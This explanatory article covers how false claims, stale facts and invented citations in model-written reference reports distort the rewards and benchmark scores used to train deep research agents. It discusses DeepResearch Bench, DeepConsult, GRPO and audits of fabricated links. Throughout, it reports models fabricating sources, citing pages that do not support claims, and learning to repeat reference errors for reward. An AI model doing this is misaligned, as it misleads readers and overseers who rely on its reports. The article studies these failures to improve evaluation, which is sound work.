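# How errors and invented citations in model-written reference reports enter the reward for research agents

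## How a reference report sets a reward, and how its mistakes get in

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell these agents, and academic groups build open ones. Many developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several reports on the same question and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. Training makes reports like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model learns to write whatever earns reward, whether or not it is true.

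One common way to score a research agent's report uses a reference report, a finished report on the same question. A second language model, the judge, scores the new report (the candidate), usually after reading it alongside the reference. The reference often comes from a stronger model, and a person may never have checked its claims. A mistake in the reference can raise the reward for candidates that repeat it or lower the reward for candidates that correct it. A mistake that affects the reward in either way is called an inherited error.

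### Why long reports have no automatic check

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check whether an answer is right. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on problems with known answers, using a fixed rule to reward it when its final answer matched. Its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At first, research agents mostly learned the same way. Li, Chen and colleagues survey the field in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). In the usual setup they describe, the reward depends on whether a short answer exactly matches a stored one, or on how much the two overlap.

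Matching a stored answer is enough for a question about the year of a treaty, but a twenty-page report on the treaty's effects has no stored answer to match. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, calls a definitive ground truth for such questions "almost impossible" to establish. Two good reports may choose different material and order it differently. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) notes that people rarely spell out in advance what a good long answer should contain, and that judging one often takes current outside information that no model has stored. A report can also do well in one respect and badly in another. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists factual support, coverage of the evidence and the handling of contradictions among the qualities a single number has to capture.

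Facts are the part a person could in principle check, but checking them is slow. For the evaluation in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the developers asked human evaluators to verify only the key conclusions and figures, because validating everything would have taken too much time and labor.

### Why developers use a reference, and why a model writes it

A judge can score a report without a reference, as in *O-Researcher* (2026), which trained a report-writing agent using a judge that saw only the question and the report. But Du and colleagues found in preliminary tests that models scoring reports in isolation gave uniformly high marks, which hid real differences in quality. A reference gives the judge something to compare the report with.

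Good evidence shows that giving the judge a reference helps, although it comes from answers much shorter than research reports. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on a held-out part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria from physicians. The model reached 23.9% when trained with a judge that scored each answer alone, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges agreed with human preferences between two answers to an instruction. Average agreement across eleven judges was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one.

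Developers have strong models write the references, rather than experts, because training takes thousands of questions and a good report takes a person hours. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. Shao and colleagues put the price of an OpenAI Deep Research report at about $1.80 on one benchmark of scientific questions. Du and colleagues took their references from reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the references for their tests of judges and DeepSeek-V3 write those for training.

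Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *DRBench Pro* that a single reference rarely captures all the relevant knowledge. They drew up 44,102 scoring items from Wikipedia for 144 research questions. The best of sixteen agents, Claude Opus 5, reached 57.04% on a measure that combines breadth and depth of coverage. Even a reference written by that agent would presumably leave out a good deal that belongs in an answer.

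### Answer key or standard of comparison

Developers use references in two ways. When the reference serves as an answer key, they tell the judge that it is correct, and the judge rewards agreement with it. Shi and colleagues, for example, describe the reference in their main prompt as "effective and factually correct" and tell the judge to check a candidate's facts against it. They also tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so a true addition can lower a candidate's score as much as an error. Some developers go further and forbid the judge to check facts for itself.

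When the reference is used for comparison, the judge scores both reports on the same criteria, and the reward depends on how the candidate's score compares with the reference's. DeepResearch Bench, for example, divides the candidate's score by the sum of the two scores. In DeepConsult, a benchmark of business questions, a judge decides whether each candidate wins, ties or loses against a report from OpenAI's agent.

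Suppose the reference dates a law to 2023 and the right year is 2024. If the reference is used as an answer key, a candidate that gives 2024 loses credit and one that gives 2023 gains it. If the judge instead compares each candidate with the reference, the effect depends on how the judge treats the date. Marking the reference down for the mistake helps every candidate by a similar amount, while ignoring the date leaves the reference's score too high and hurts every candidate by a similar amount. Neither changes the candidates' order much. The order changes when the judge treats the reference as evidence about the year, which a judge with no information about the law and no access to a search engine may well do without being told to.

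### Four kinds of error

The mistakes in a reference differ in how they arise and in what it takes to find them.

- A false claim was wrong when the model wrote it. A report on the DeepSeek model above would contain one if it gave 86.7% as the model's average score for single answers in the mathematics competition. Guo and colleagues reached 86.7% by having the model answer many times and taking the most common answer; the single-answer figure was 77.9%.
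- A stale fact was true when the model wrote it and is no longer true. In the first results from DeepResearch Bench, in 2025, Gemini Deep Research had the highest overall score. By February 2026 the AgentCPM Team (2026), in *AgentCPM-Report*, listed four systems above it.
- A fabricated source is a citation to a page or work that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, recall the case of Mata v. Avianca, in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney in 2023 for a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up.
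- A real source may fail to support the claim that cites it. Rao and colleagues counted about 113 links per question in reports by Gemini Deep Research. A report that gave this figure and cited the DeepSeek paper for it would have a true claim, a real source and no connection between them.

A dead link is weak evidence of fabrication, since pages also disappear. Rao and colleagues therefore count a link as invented only if it fails to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy of it. This test can still count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. A working link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and checking for this takes more work because someone has to read the page. Du and colleagues had a model do this and found that the cited page supported the claim for 81.44% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 77.96% of OpenAI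 Deep Research's.

### Three routes into the reward

The most obvious route is direct comparison, in which the judge sees the reference while scoring. In one training setup that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge reads the question, the candidate answer and a reference "written by experts or stronger LLMs", then gives a mark from 1 to 10, which a formula rescales to between 0 and 1. How much one false claim in the reference changes the reward depends on how much weight the judge gives it, and the final number doesn't show that.

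Citation overlap can be scored without a judge. In one stage of training, the AgentCPM Team rewards a paragraph for citing the same documents as the paragraph that a larger teacher model wrote. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's citations that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's citations that appear in the candidate. If a reference paragraph has five citations and one is to a page that does not support its claim, a candidate that copies all five scores 1.0, while one that replaces the bad citation with a better page scores 0.8. If the reference cites a fabricated source, an agent that cites only pages it has opened can't match that citation. This lowers the highest score the agent can get, but mostly doesn't change how honest candidates rank against each other. An irrelevant but real page is easy to match, so the model can learn to cite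 it.

A model can also turn the reference into a checklist of separate criteria, and the judge then scores the candidate against the checklist, often without seeing the reference. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), even the reference is a model's own synthesis, and a model derives yes-or-no criteria from it. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, each labeled by importance. In the version with fixed weights, an "Essential" criterion counts 1.0 and an "Optional" one 0.3, so a false claim that becomes an essential criterion distorts the score more than three times as much as one that becomes optional.

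Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reference affects the quality of the checklist. They also say a judge should be able to apply each criterion on its own, without outside context or knowledge of the field. This makes scoring more consistent, but it leaves the judge without the information it would need to notice that a criterion is false. For example, a judge can easily mark whether a report meets the criterion "The report dates the law to 2023", but if it sees only this line, it has no source to check the date against.

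A checklist can mislead even when the reference is right. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a test in which a model compared candidate answers with a correct answer from a human expert and wrote new criteria for whatever the candidates lacked. The new criteria tended to turn the expert's particular choices into requirements, which risked penalizing other valid answers. A reference can also influence checklists written without it. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write checklists from the question alone, under a teacher that sees the reference answer. If the references had a consistent fault, the model could repeat it in checklists for questions that have no reference.

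### From reward to training: GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, DR Tulu and O-Researcher, among others. For each question the model writes a group of reports, and each report gets a reward. The method then turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

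Training makes a report with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and gives no push to a report with an advantage of zero. The formula works as well with graded marks as with right-or-wrong ones, which is why *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) recommends it for open-ended writing. As Rane, Tyagi and Manry explain in *OR Else* (2026), every word of a report receives the same advantage, so a false sentence in a well-rewarded report gets the same push as the true sentences around it. The advantage also depends on how the developer calculates the standard deviation. The example below divides by the number of reports.

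### A worked example with ten claims

In this example, an answer key has ten claims, one of which is false, and a judge gives a report 0.1 for each claim in the key that the report repeats. The model writes four reports. Reports A and B contain all nine true claims, and C and D contain eight. A and C also repeat the false claim, while B and D correct it. The last two columns show what would happen if the key were right.

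| Report | True claims | Tenth claim | Reward from the key | Advantage | Reward against the truth | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | repeats the error | 1.0 | +1.41 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 9 | corrects it | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| C | 8 | repeats the error | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.41 |
| D | 8 | corrects it | 0.8 | −1.41 | 0.9 | 0 |

The mean reward is 0.9 in both cases and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so a reward 0.1 above the mean becomes an advantage of 1.41. Report B, the most accurate of the four, loses its whole advantage to A, which copied the error. The penalty falls on D, and C gets none despite being the least accurate. Under the other common convention, which divides by one less than the number of reports when calculating the standard deviation, 1.41 becomes 1.22 and the order stays the same.

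How much one false claim matters in a much longer key depends on how much else separates the reports. If the key has a hundred claims, one of them false, and the four reports differ only as before, the rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. The advantages are still +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is now a tenth as large. Real reports would differ on many of the hundred claims. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the false claim would change a report's advantage by only 0.2 relative to a rival's.

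The error also has no effect when all four reports treat it the same way. If all of them repeat it, each gains 0.1, the mean rises by 0.1, and the advantages don't change. So an inherited error harms training on questions where the model gets the fact right in some attempts and wrong in others, because it pushes the model toward the wrong version.

### Inherited errors and the judge's own mistakes

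A true claim can also lose credit because the judge misread it, lacked knowledge of the subject, or gave more weight to something else. Researchers can distinguish these errors from those inherited from the reference by having the same judge score the same candidate again with a corrected reference. The score will recover if the reference caused the loss and stay low if the judge did.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar experiment on short answers. It used 26 answers that a question-answering dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.291 and 0.339 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.645 and 0.780. The references therefore caused much of the lost credit, and the judges or the facts they received must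 have caused the rest. These references were mostly incomplete, though, and few were false. In a larger set of 624 answers, reference-based judging was too strict 66 times and too lenient only 5 times. A reference with false claims would presumably add more lenient errors, because answers that repeat those claims would get credit.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested judges on full reports without giving them a reference, so the failures they describe come from the judges. Some judges picked unsuitable criteria, and some lacked the up-to-date knowledge that the report called for. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports 91.87% of the time, but put four reports in the right order in only a third of cases. The "right" order still depends partly on a reference, because it draws on DeepResearch Bench scores, which depend on a comparison with Gemini's reports.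 Human reviewers removed only the cases where they disagreed completely with the automatic scores.

Averaging scores from several judges also helps with only one of the two faults. If the judges make unrelated mistakes, some of them cancel out. An inherited error remains, because every judge reads the same reference. Shi and colleagues found that a reference raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. That is a gain in reliability if the reference is sound, but a wrong reference can also make judges agree more, and their agreement would then look like confirmation of the mistake.

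## DeepResearch Bench: Gemini's reports as the standard of comparison

DeepResearch Bench shows in detail how a comparison with a model-written report works, because Du and colleagues published the formula and prompts. They presented the benchmark at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and developers of research agents still use it to test their systems.

The benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues decided how many tasks each field should get using 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A model picked out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of research and sorted them by field. People with PhDs or more than five years of experience in a field then wrote the tasks. One task is to identify the world's ten strongest insurance companies and compare them on financing,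 reputation, growth, dividends and prospects in China. Models write the references and scoring criteria and assign the marks.

### How RACE scores a report

The benchmark's score for report quality is RACE, short for Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation. It works in four steps.

1. The judge reads the task and sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and RACE uses the averages. An example in the prompt, about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, has weights of 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.
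2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria for this particular task, with weights that add up to 1. In the prompt's example about remote work and commercial property, a criterion on the effects on offices, shops and industrial buildings has a weight of 0.20 within comprehensiveness.
3. The judge reads the candidate and the reference together and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
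4. A formula combines the marks into a weighted total for each report and then compares the totals:

S = candidate's total ÷ (candidate's total + reference's total)

A candidate that matches the reference gets 0.5, which the results tables show as 50. Scores bunch closely around that value. If the reference's total is 8.0, a candidate with full marks gets only 0.556.

The judge writes the weights and criteria from the task alone, so a false claim in the reference can't become a criterion. It can affect the score only when the judge marks the two reports side by side. The marking prompt labels them article 1 and article 2, without identifying either as the reference or as correct. RACE is therefore a clear case of comparison use.

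Factual accuracy is not one of the four dimensions. The prompts define comprehensiveness as the breadth, depth and relevance of the coverage, and insight as the depth, originality, logic and value of the analysis. A judge may write a criterion for correct figures, but these definitions do not require one.

### Where the references came from

Du and colleagues selected their reference reports from ones that Gemini Deep Research, then running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced in April 2025. They call the reference reports high-quality but don't describe checking their facts. They also could not confirm whether Google had changed the product while they were collecting the reports.

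The original judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that runs on the same model that wrote the reference may have learned some of the same false facts, and would then be unlikely to detect them. Du and colleagues tested judges from other companies. On a combined measure of agreement with human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.56 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.28, but Claude cost $0.47 per query and Gemini cost $0.13.

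DeepResearch Bench also scored Gemini Deep Research as a candidate, using reports from the last days of April 2025. Gemini averaged 48.88, close to the 50 expected when an agent's reports are compared with other reports by the same agent. OpenAI Deep Research averaged 46.98, Perplexity Deep Research 42.25 and Grok Deeper Search 40.24.

### How well RACE agrees with experts

Du and colleagues used a reference because judges gave uniformly high marks without one, and Liu and colleagues later saw the same pattern in their own tests. Their judges mostly scored reports 80 or 85 when reading them in isolation, so reports of clearly different quality often tied. When the judges compared two reports directly, they picked the better one 24.8 percentage points more often, on average, than when they scored each report separately.

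Du and colleagues tested RACE against human judgment by having three experts score reports by four agents on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. Four reports make six pairs per task, or 300 pairs in total. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method and the experts' average scores ranked the same report higher. It also gives a combined measure, which averages this share with three correlations.

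| Method | Agreement on pairs | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 71.33% | 72.56 |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.56% | 69.75 |
| RACE without the reference | 66.56% | 68.19 |
| Judge with a simple prompt | 58.89% | 60.46 |
| Experts with one another | 68.44% | not given |

The reference improved agreement on about 14 of the 300 pairs, but most of the improvement over the simple prompt remained when Du and colleagues removed the reference. One of the three correlations, between the agents' average scores from RACE and from the experts, was 99.54%. However, it is based on only four agents, and the simple prompt reached 98.89%.

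None of these figures show whether RACE detects false claims, because the experts had little time to look for any. They spent about an hour and a half on each set of four reports, or some 22 minutes per report, while Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes. An expert would notice some mistakes but could not compare dozens of claims with their sources. The agreement mostly shows that RACE ranks reports roughly as an informed person does after a fairly quick read.

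### What one wrong date does to the score

Suppose again that the reference dates a law to 2023, while the candidate correctly gives 2024. The two reports are otherwise equally good.

| What the judge does | Candidate's total | Reference's total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the difference | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.500 |
| Wrongly marks the candidate down for contradicting the reference | 7.6 | 8.0 | 0.487 |
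| Spots the reference's error and marks it down | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.513 |

Another candidate that repeats the wrong year would score 0.500 whether the judge misses the error or catches it and lowers both reports to 7.6. Correcting the year, however, could raise or lower the candidate's score. If the penalties are equal in size, correcting it raises the score on average only if the judge favors the correct report in more than half of the cases where the disagreement affects its scores.

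A difference of 0.013 is almost a quarter of the distance between the score of a candidate that equals the reference and the score of one with full marks. But taking 0.4 off the total is a heavy penalty for a single date. A criterion with a weight of 0.20, in a dimension with a weight of 0.30, makes up 6% of the total. If the judge takes two marks off the candidate on that criterion, its total falls from 8 to 7.88 and its score from 0.5 to 0.496.

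Either change would barely affect the benchmark's average over 100 tasks. It would matter more if a developer used the score as a reward under GRPO. If the standard deviation of a group's rewards were 0.02, a gap of 0.013 would change a report's advantage by 0.65 relative to that of another report in the group.

Judges sometimes mark down the correct report. Liu and colleagues examined 52 cases in which judges had picked the wrong report. In four of them (7.7%), the judge lacked some knowledge and treated true facts as fabricated. In another four, it overlooked or tolerated missing or fictional sources, often because precise numbers had misled it. Liu and colleagues chose cases that at least two of three models had got wrong, so these shares don't show how often judges make such mistakes in ordinary use.

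### Why the judge sees no sources

Before scoring, Du and colleagues have a model remove links, citation marks, footnotes and reference lists from the reports, because long or complicated citations can disturb the judge's scoring. The judge therefore sees claims without their sources. A candidate may cite the official text of the law for the year 2024, but the judge sees only that the two reports give different years. A fabricated source in the reference doesn't lower the reference's score, because the claim it was meant to support looks like any other.

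Liu and colleagues found that removing web addresses from reports hardly changed how well language models judged them. But the test could not have shown much benefit from reading citations, because many of the labels they used as correct answers came from RACE, which had ignored citations too.

A separate score called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) deals with citations. A model extracts each statement in the candidate along with the address it cites, and removes duplicates. A program then fetches the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT reports two numbers:

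- Citation accuracy is the share of statements that their pages support, calculated for each task and then averaged.
- Effective citations is the average number of supported statements per task.

Du and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether a cited page supported a statement, and compared its decisions with those of people on 100 statements. It agreed with 96% of the human decisions that a page supported a statement and with 92% of the decisions that it did not. FACT checks only the candidate report's citations, not the reference report's, and its results don't change the RACE score.

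Because Gemini Deep Research was also a candidate, its FACT results give an idea of how well the reference reports cite their sources. It averaged 111.21 supported statements per task with a citation accuracy of 81.44%, which implies that roughly 25 statements in a typical report cited a page that didn't support them. Perplexity Deep Research (90.24%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search (93.68%) both had higher citation accuracy. Citation accuracy measures only whether the cited page supports the statement, so an unsupported statement can still be true and a supported one can repeat a mistake on the page. Rao and colleagues counted invented links separately.

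Gemini's citation accuracy was lower in later tests. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 78.30%. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the OPPO AI Agent Team had experts rewrite the same 100 tasks with longer and stricter instructions, and Gemini's accuracy fell to 57.09%. The reference reports answered the original, shorter tasks, so the earlier figure and the 78.30% are better guides to their accuracy.

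A report can score well on RACE despite poor citations. In the results that Zhu and colleagues list, an open-source LangChain agent running on GPT-5 scored 50.60 on RACE, ahead of Gemini Deep Research at 49.71, but its citation accuracy was 34.74%, less than half of Gemini's. Some of that gap may come from formatting. In their own agent, Zhu and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 tends to put several citations at the end of a paragraph, which makes it hard to match each source to its statement.

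### How developers use the benchmark in 2026

Zhu and colleagues kept the original arrangement, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and Gemini Deep Research reports as the references. On the project's website, Du and colleagues also name Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The judge had changed by May, when *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the official judge and GPT-5.4 mini as the model used for FACT.

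A newer judge from another company is less likely to make the same mistakes as Gemini, and its training data may cover events after April 2025, when the references were written. But changing the judge does not correct errors in the references, and scores from different judges can't be compared directly.

The best agents now score higher than the references. Zhu and colleagues built a system in which one agent collects sources and notes in a set of files and another writes the report from them. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 53.94. A reference report is usually chosen because it comes from a stronger model, but that reason no longer holds for such a system. If its reports are also more accurate than Gemini's, more of the disagreements between them will come from errors in the reference, and a judge that trusts the reference will wrongly mark down the system's reports more often.

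*DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) avoids model-written references altogether. It scores 132 tasks with 9,430 criteria drawn from reports by human experts.

### DeepConsult: OpenAI's reports as the standard

DeepConsult applies the same idea to about a hundred business questions, on subjects such as market analysis, strategy and investment risk. The reference is usually a report from OpenAI Deep Research. According to Zhu and colleagues, the judge sees the two reports in random order and compares them on instruction-following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. In a version run by the search company You.com, the judge repeats each comparison six times, and a candidate wins if the judge prefers it at least four times.

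Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini Deep Research won 61.27% of its comparisons with OpenAI's reports, tied 31.13% and lost 7.60%. Their system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, won 80% of its comparisons on a sample of 20 questions. It won every comparison on comprehensiveness and completeness, but only 20% of those on writing quality.

As in RACE, none of the four criteria is accuracy. A wrong figure in OpenAI's report affects the result only if it changes which report wins, because the margin doesn't count. Repeating the comparison reduces the effects of chance and order, but it doesn't help if the judge treats the wrong figure as correct, because it will probably do so all six times.

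### From evaluation to training

DeepResearch Bench and DeepConsult are evaluations. An error in one of their reference reports can make the ranking of agents wrong, but it doesn't change a model unless a developer trains on the score. No published pipeline appears to use the RACE formula, with its reference report, as the reward for a research agent.

*O-Researcher* used RACE's four dimensions in its GRPO reward but gave its judge no reference report. The average score across the dimensions made up 60% of the reward, and tool use and formatting made up 20% each. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested on the official DeepResearch Bench prompts, but its training rewards came from a judge that scored reports against a checklist.

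RACE could also influence training indirectly. Liu and colleagues used their RACE-based rankings to test both judges and the reward models that score answers during training. A developer who selects a reward model by its results on this test will tend to get one that agrees with RACE, including where a Gemini reference misled the judge.

For other kinds of text, developers do train on comparisons with model-written references. *Writing-RL* (2025) trained models to produce long-form writing by having a judge compare each text with a reference from a language model. These comparisons separated good texts from weaker ones better than scoring each text alone. The developers tried references from several models and found that the quality of the reference mattered, because it determines how hard it is to earn a positive reward. Their benchmarks measured writing, so the results don't show whether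 the models learned factual errors from the references.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also favor the reference. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a comparison prompt for training on general tasks. The judge has to choose the better of two answers, and factuality is one of the listed considerations. But the prompt describes one answer as "a high-quality reference answer" and the other as one that "may need improvement". The judge is still free to prefer the candidate, but if it can't determine when the law was passed, these descriptions give it a reason to believe the reference.

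## An audit of links: how many sources in such reports never existed, and what checking removes

RACE removes links before the judge reads the reports, so an invented source in a Gemini reference can't change a candidate's RACE score. Invented sources matter more when a developer rewards an agent for citing the same pages as the reference, or when the judge sees the citations and treats them as evidence. Rao and colleagues published an audit in April 2026 that can be used to estimate how many sources are invented. They tested links from reports on the DeepResearch Bench tasks and from answers to ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields.

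### How the audit tested links

For DeepResearch Bench, Rao and colleagues used reports that Du and colleagues had already collected. For ExpertQA, they ran three models with web search themselves. A program requested the page behind each link and marked the link as failed if the server returned an error, the connection broke or the request timed out. A 403 error didn't count as a failure, because publishers often use it to turn away automated visitors. The program then looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy from any date, the link counted as stale, meaning the page had existed but was now gone. Rao and colleagues classed the rest as "hallucinated", or invented.

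Some errors in this method make the count of invented links too high. One cause is gaps in the archive, and its uneven coverage could matter for a benchmark with half its tasks in Chinese. A server that limits bulk requests can also make a live page look dead. Rao and colleagues had this problem with Reddit and counted Reddit links in the ExpertQA answers as live. The DeepResearch Bench reports contain 456 Reddit links, mostly from Gemini Deep Research. Even if the audit had wrongly counted all 456 as Gemini's inventions, removing them would only lower Gemini's rate from 13.3% to about 9%.

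Other errors make the count too low. Some sites return an ordinary page for any address, so an invented link to them appears to work. Leaving out links that return 403 errors may lower the count further. Rao and colleagues opened 383 such links from ExpertQA in a real browser and concluded that 99.7% were not dead. But in 83.8% of cases the browser met a paywall or some other block. This shows only that the site is running, so a link to an invented article on a publisher's site could easily pass the check.

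Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds. But gaps in the archive inflate the count of invented links, so it is safer to treat the rates as estimates that could be too high or too low.

### What the audit found

Rao and colleagues report 53,090 links from ten systems on DeepResearch Bench and 168,021 from three models on ExpertQA. Their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the total of 53,090 probably includes systems they left out of the analysis. Each percentage is for a single system and doesn't depend on that total. The table shows six of the ten systems.

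| System | Links | Failed | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

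Gemini 2.5 Pro invented links almost three times as often when it worked as a deep research agent as when it answered with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent working through many steps may blend parts of addresses it has seen into new ones. OpenAI's agent invented links much less often, perhaps because it cites only pages it has opened. Rao and colleagues couldn't check either explanation because they had no access to the products' internal design.

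Four OpenAI models with ordinary search had no stale links. This suggests that they were writing addresses from memory, because a system that takes links from a search index should sometimes pick up a page that has since disappeared. But the samples are small, and GPT-4.1 had only about 18 failed links.

The main ExpertQA results count invented and stale links together. The share of links that failed was 4.20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.47% for GPT-5.1 and 9.38% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Failure rates also varied by subject. Across the three models, 5.4% of links failed on business questions and 11.4% on theology questions. On medical questions, 17.4% of Claude's links failed, compared with 5.3% of Gemini's, so the best model for writing references may depend on the field.

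### About 15 invented links per Gemini report

An average Gemini report had 113.1 links, of which 13.3%, or about 15, were invented. Another six were stale. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per report, of which between one and two were invented.

The estimated average of 15 invented links per report probably gives a fair idea of the benchmark's reference reports, because they came from the same product, in the same month, for the same 100 tasks. But the audited reports are Gemini's candidate entries, and nothing shows that they are the same files as the references. The reports that Du and colleagues selected as references may have had more or fewer invented links than the rest. Individual reports may also have varied widely, some with almost none and others with several dozen. Running the same test on the reference files would show how many they contain.

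Suppose a developer rewarded citation overlap with a reference that had 113 links, 15 of them invented. A candidate that cited all 98 real pages and nothing else would get an F1 score of 0.93, the highest possible for an agent that cites only real pages.

FACT, the benchmark's citation check, found roughly 25 unsupported statements per Gemini report. The 15 invented links also can't be added to that count, because a statement that cites a nonexistent page would presumably fail the check too.

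### Measurements on newer agents

The DeepResearch Bench reports in the audit date from April and May 2025. Newer models give links that nearly always work, but the linked pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models in May 2026 on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions with short answers. Each model worked as a research agent with web search. A program extracted the citations and fetched the pages, and a model judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows four of the models.

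| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Onweller and colleagues did not look for archived copies, so their figures don't separate invented links from stale ones. But only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, so hardly any of them can have been obvious inventions.

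The support figures are harder to interpret. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain, which means many of these claims may be true. The program also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the model may not have meant it to cover. These choices could explain part of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 48.5% and the 81.44% that Gemini Deep Research scored on FACT in 2025, so the gap doesn't show that Gemini got worse.

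More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all links still worked. They suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when there are too many to combine. This matters because developers may choose a long search for a reference report, hoping to make it more reliable.

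*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents through each stage of their research. About 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% were supported by a retrieved page, but not by the one cited. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the study used 100 tasks selected as likely to cause mistakes. On *DRACO* (Rao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

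Models still invent many sources when they can't search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested 26 models without web access. Among the five released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference. Across all 26, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. The models rarely repeated fabricated references already circulating in published papers. If different models also rarely invent the same references, comparing their citations could catch many fabrications.

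### Removing links that lead nowhere

Before developers use a report as a reference, they can check whether each cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the authors, title and other details are right. The first check takes the least work because no person or model has to read the page.

Rao and colleagues released a tool for this called urlhealth, which is 83 lines of code. It sorts links into four groups:

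- Live links return a page normally.
- Dead links return a "not found" error, but the Wayback Machine has a copy.
- Likely invented links return the same error and have no archived copy.
- Unknown links return some other error or don't connect.

Rao and colleagues gave the tool to three models answering 435 ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links, replace those that failed and check again. The table compares answers written with and without the tool.

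| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool | Average rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

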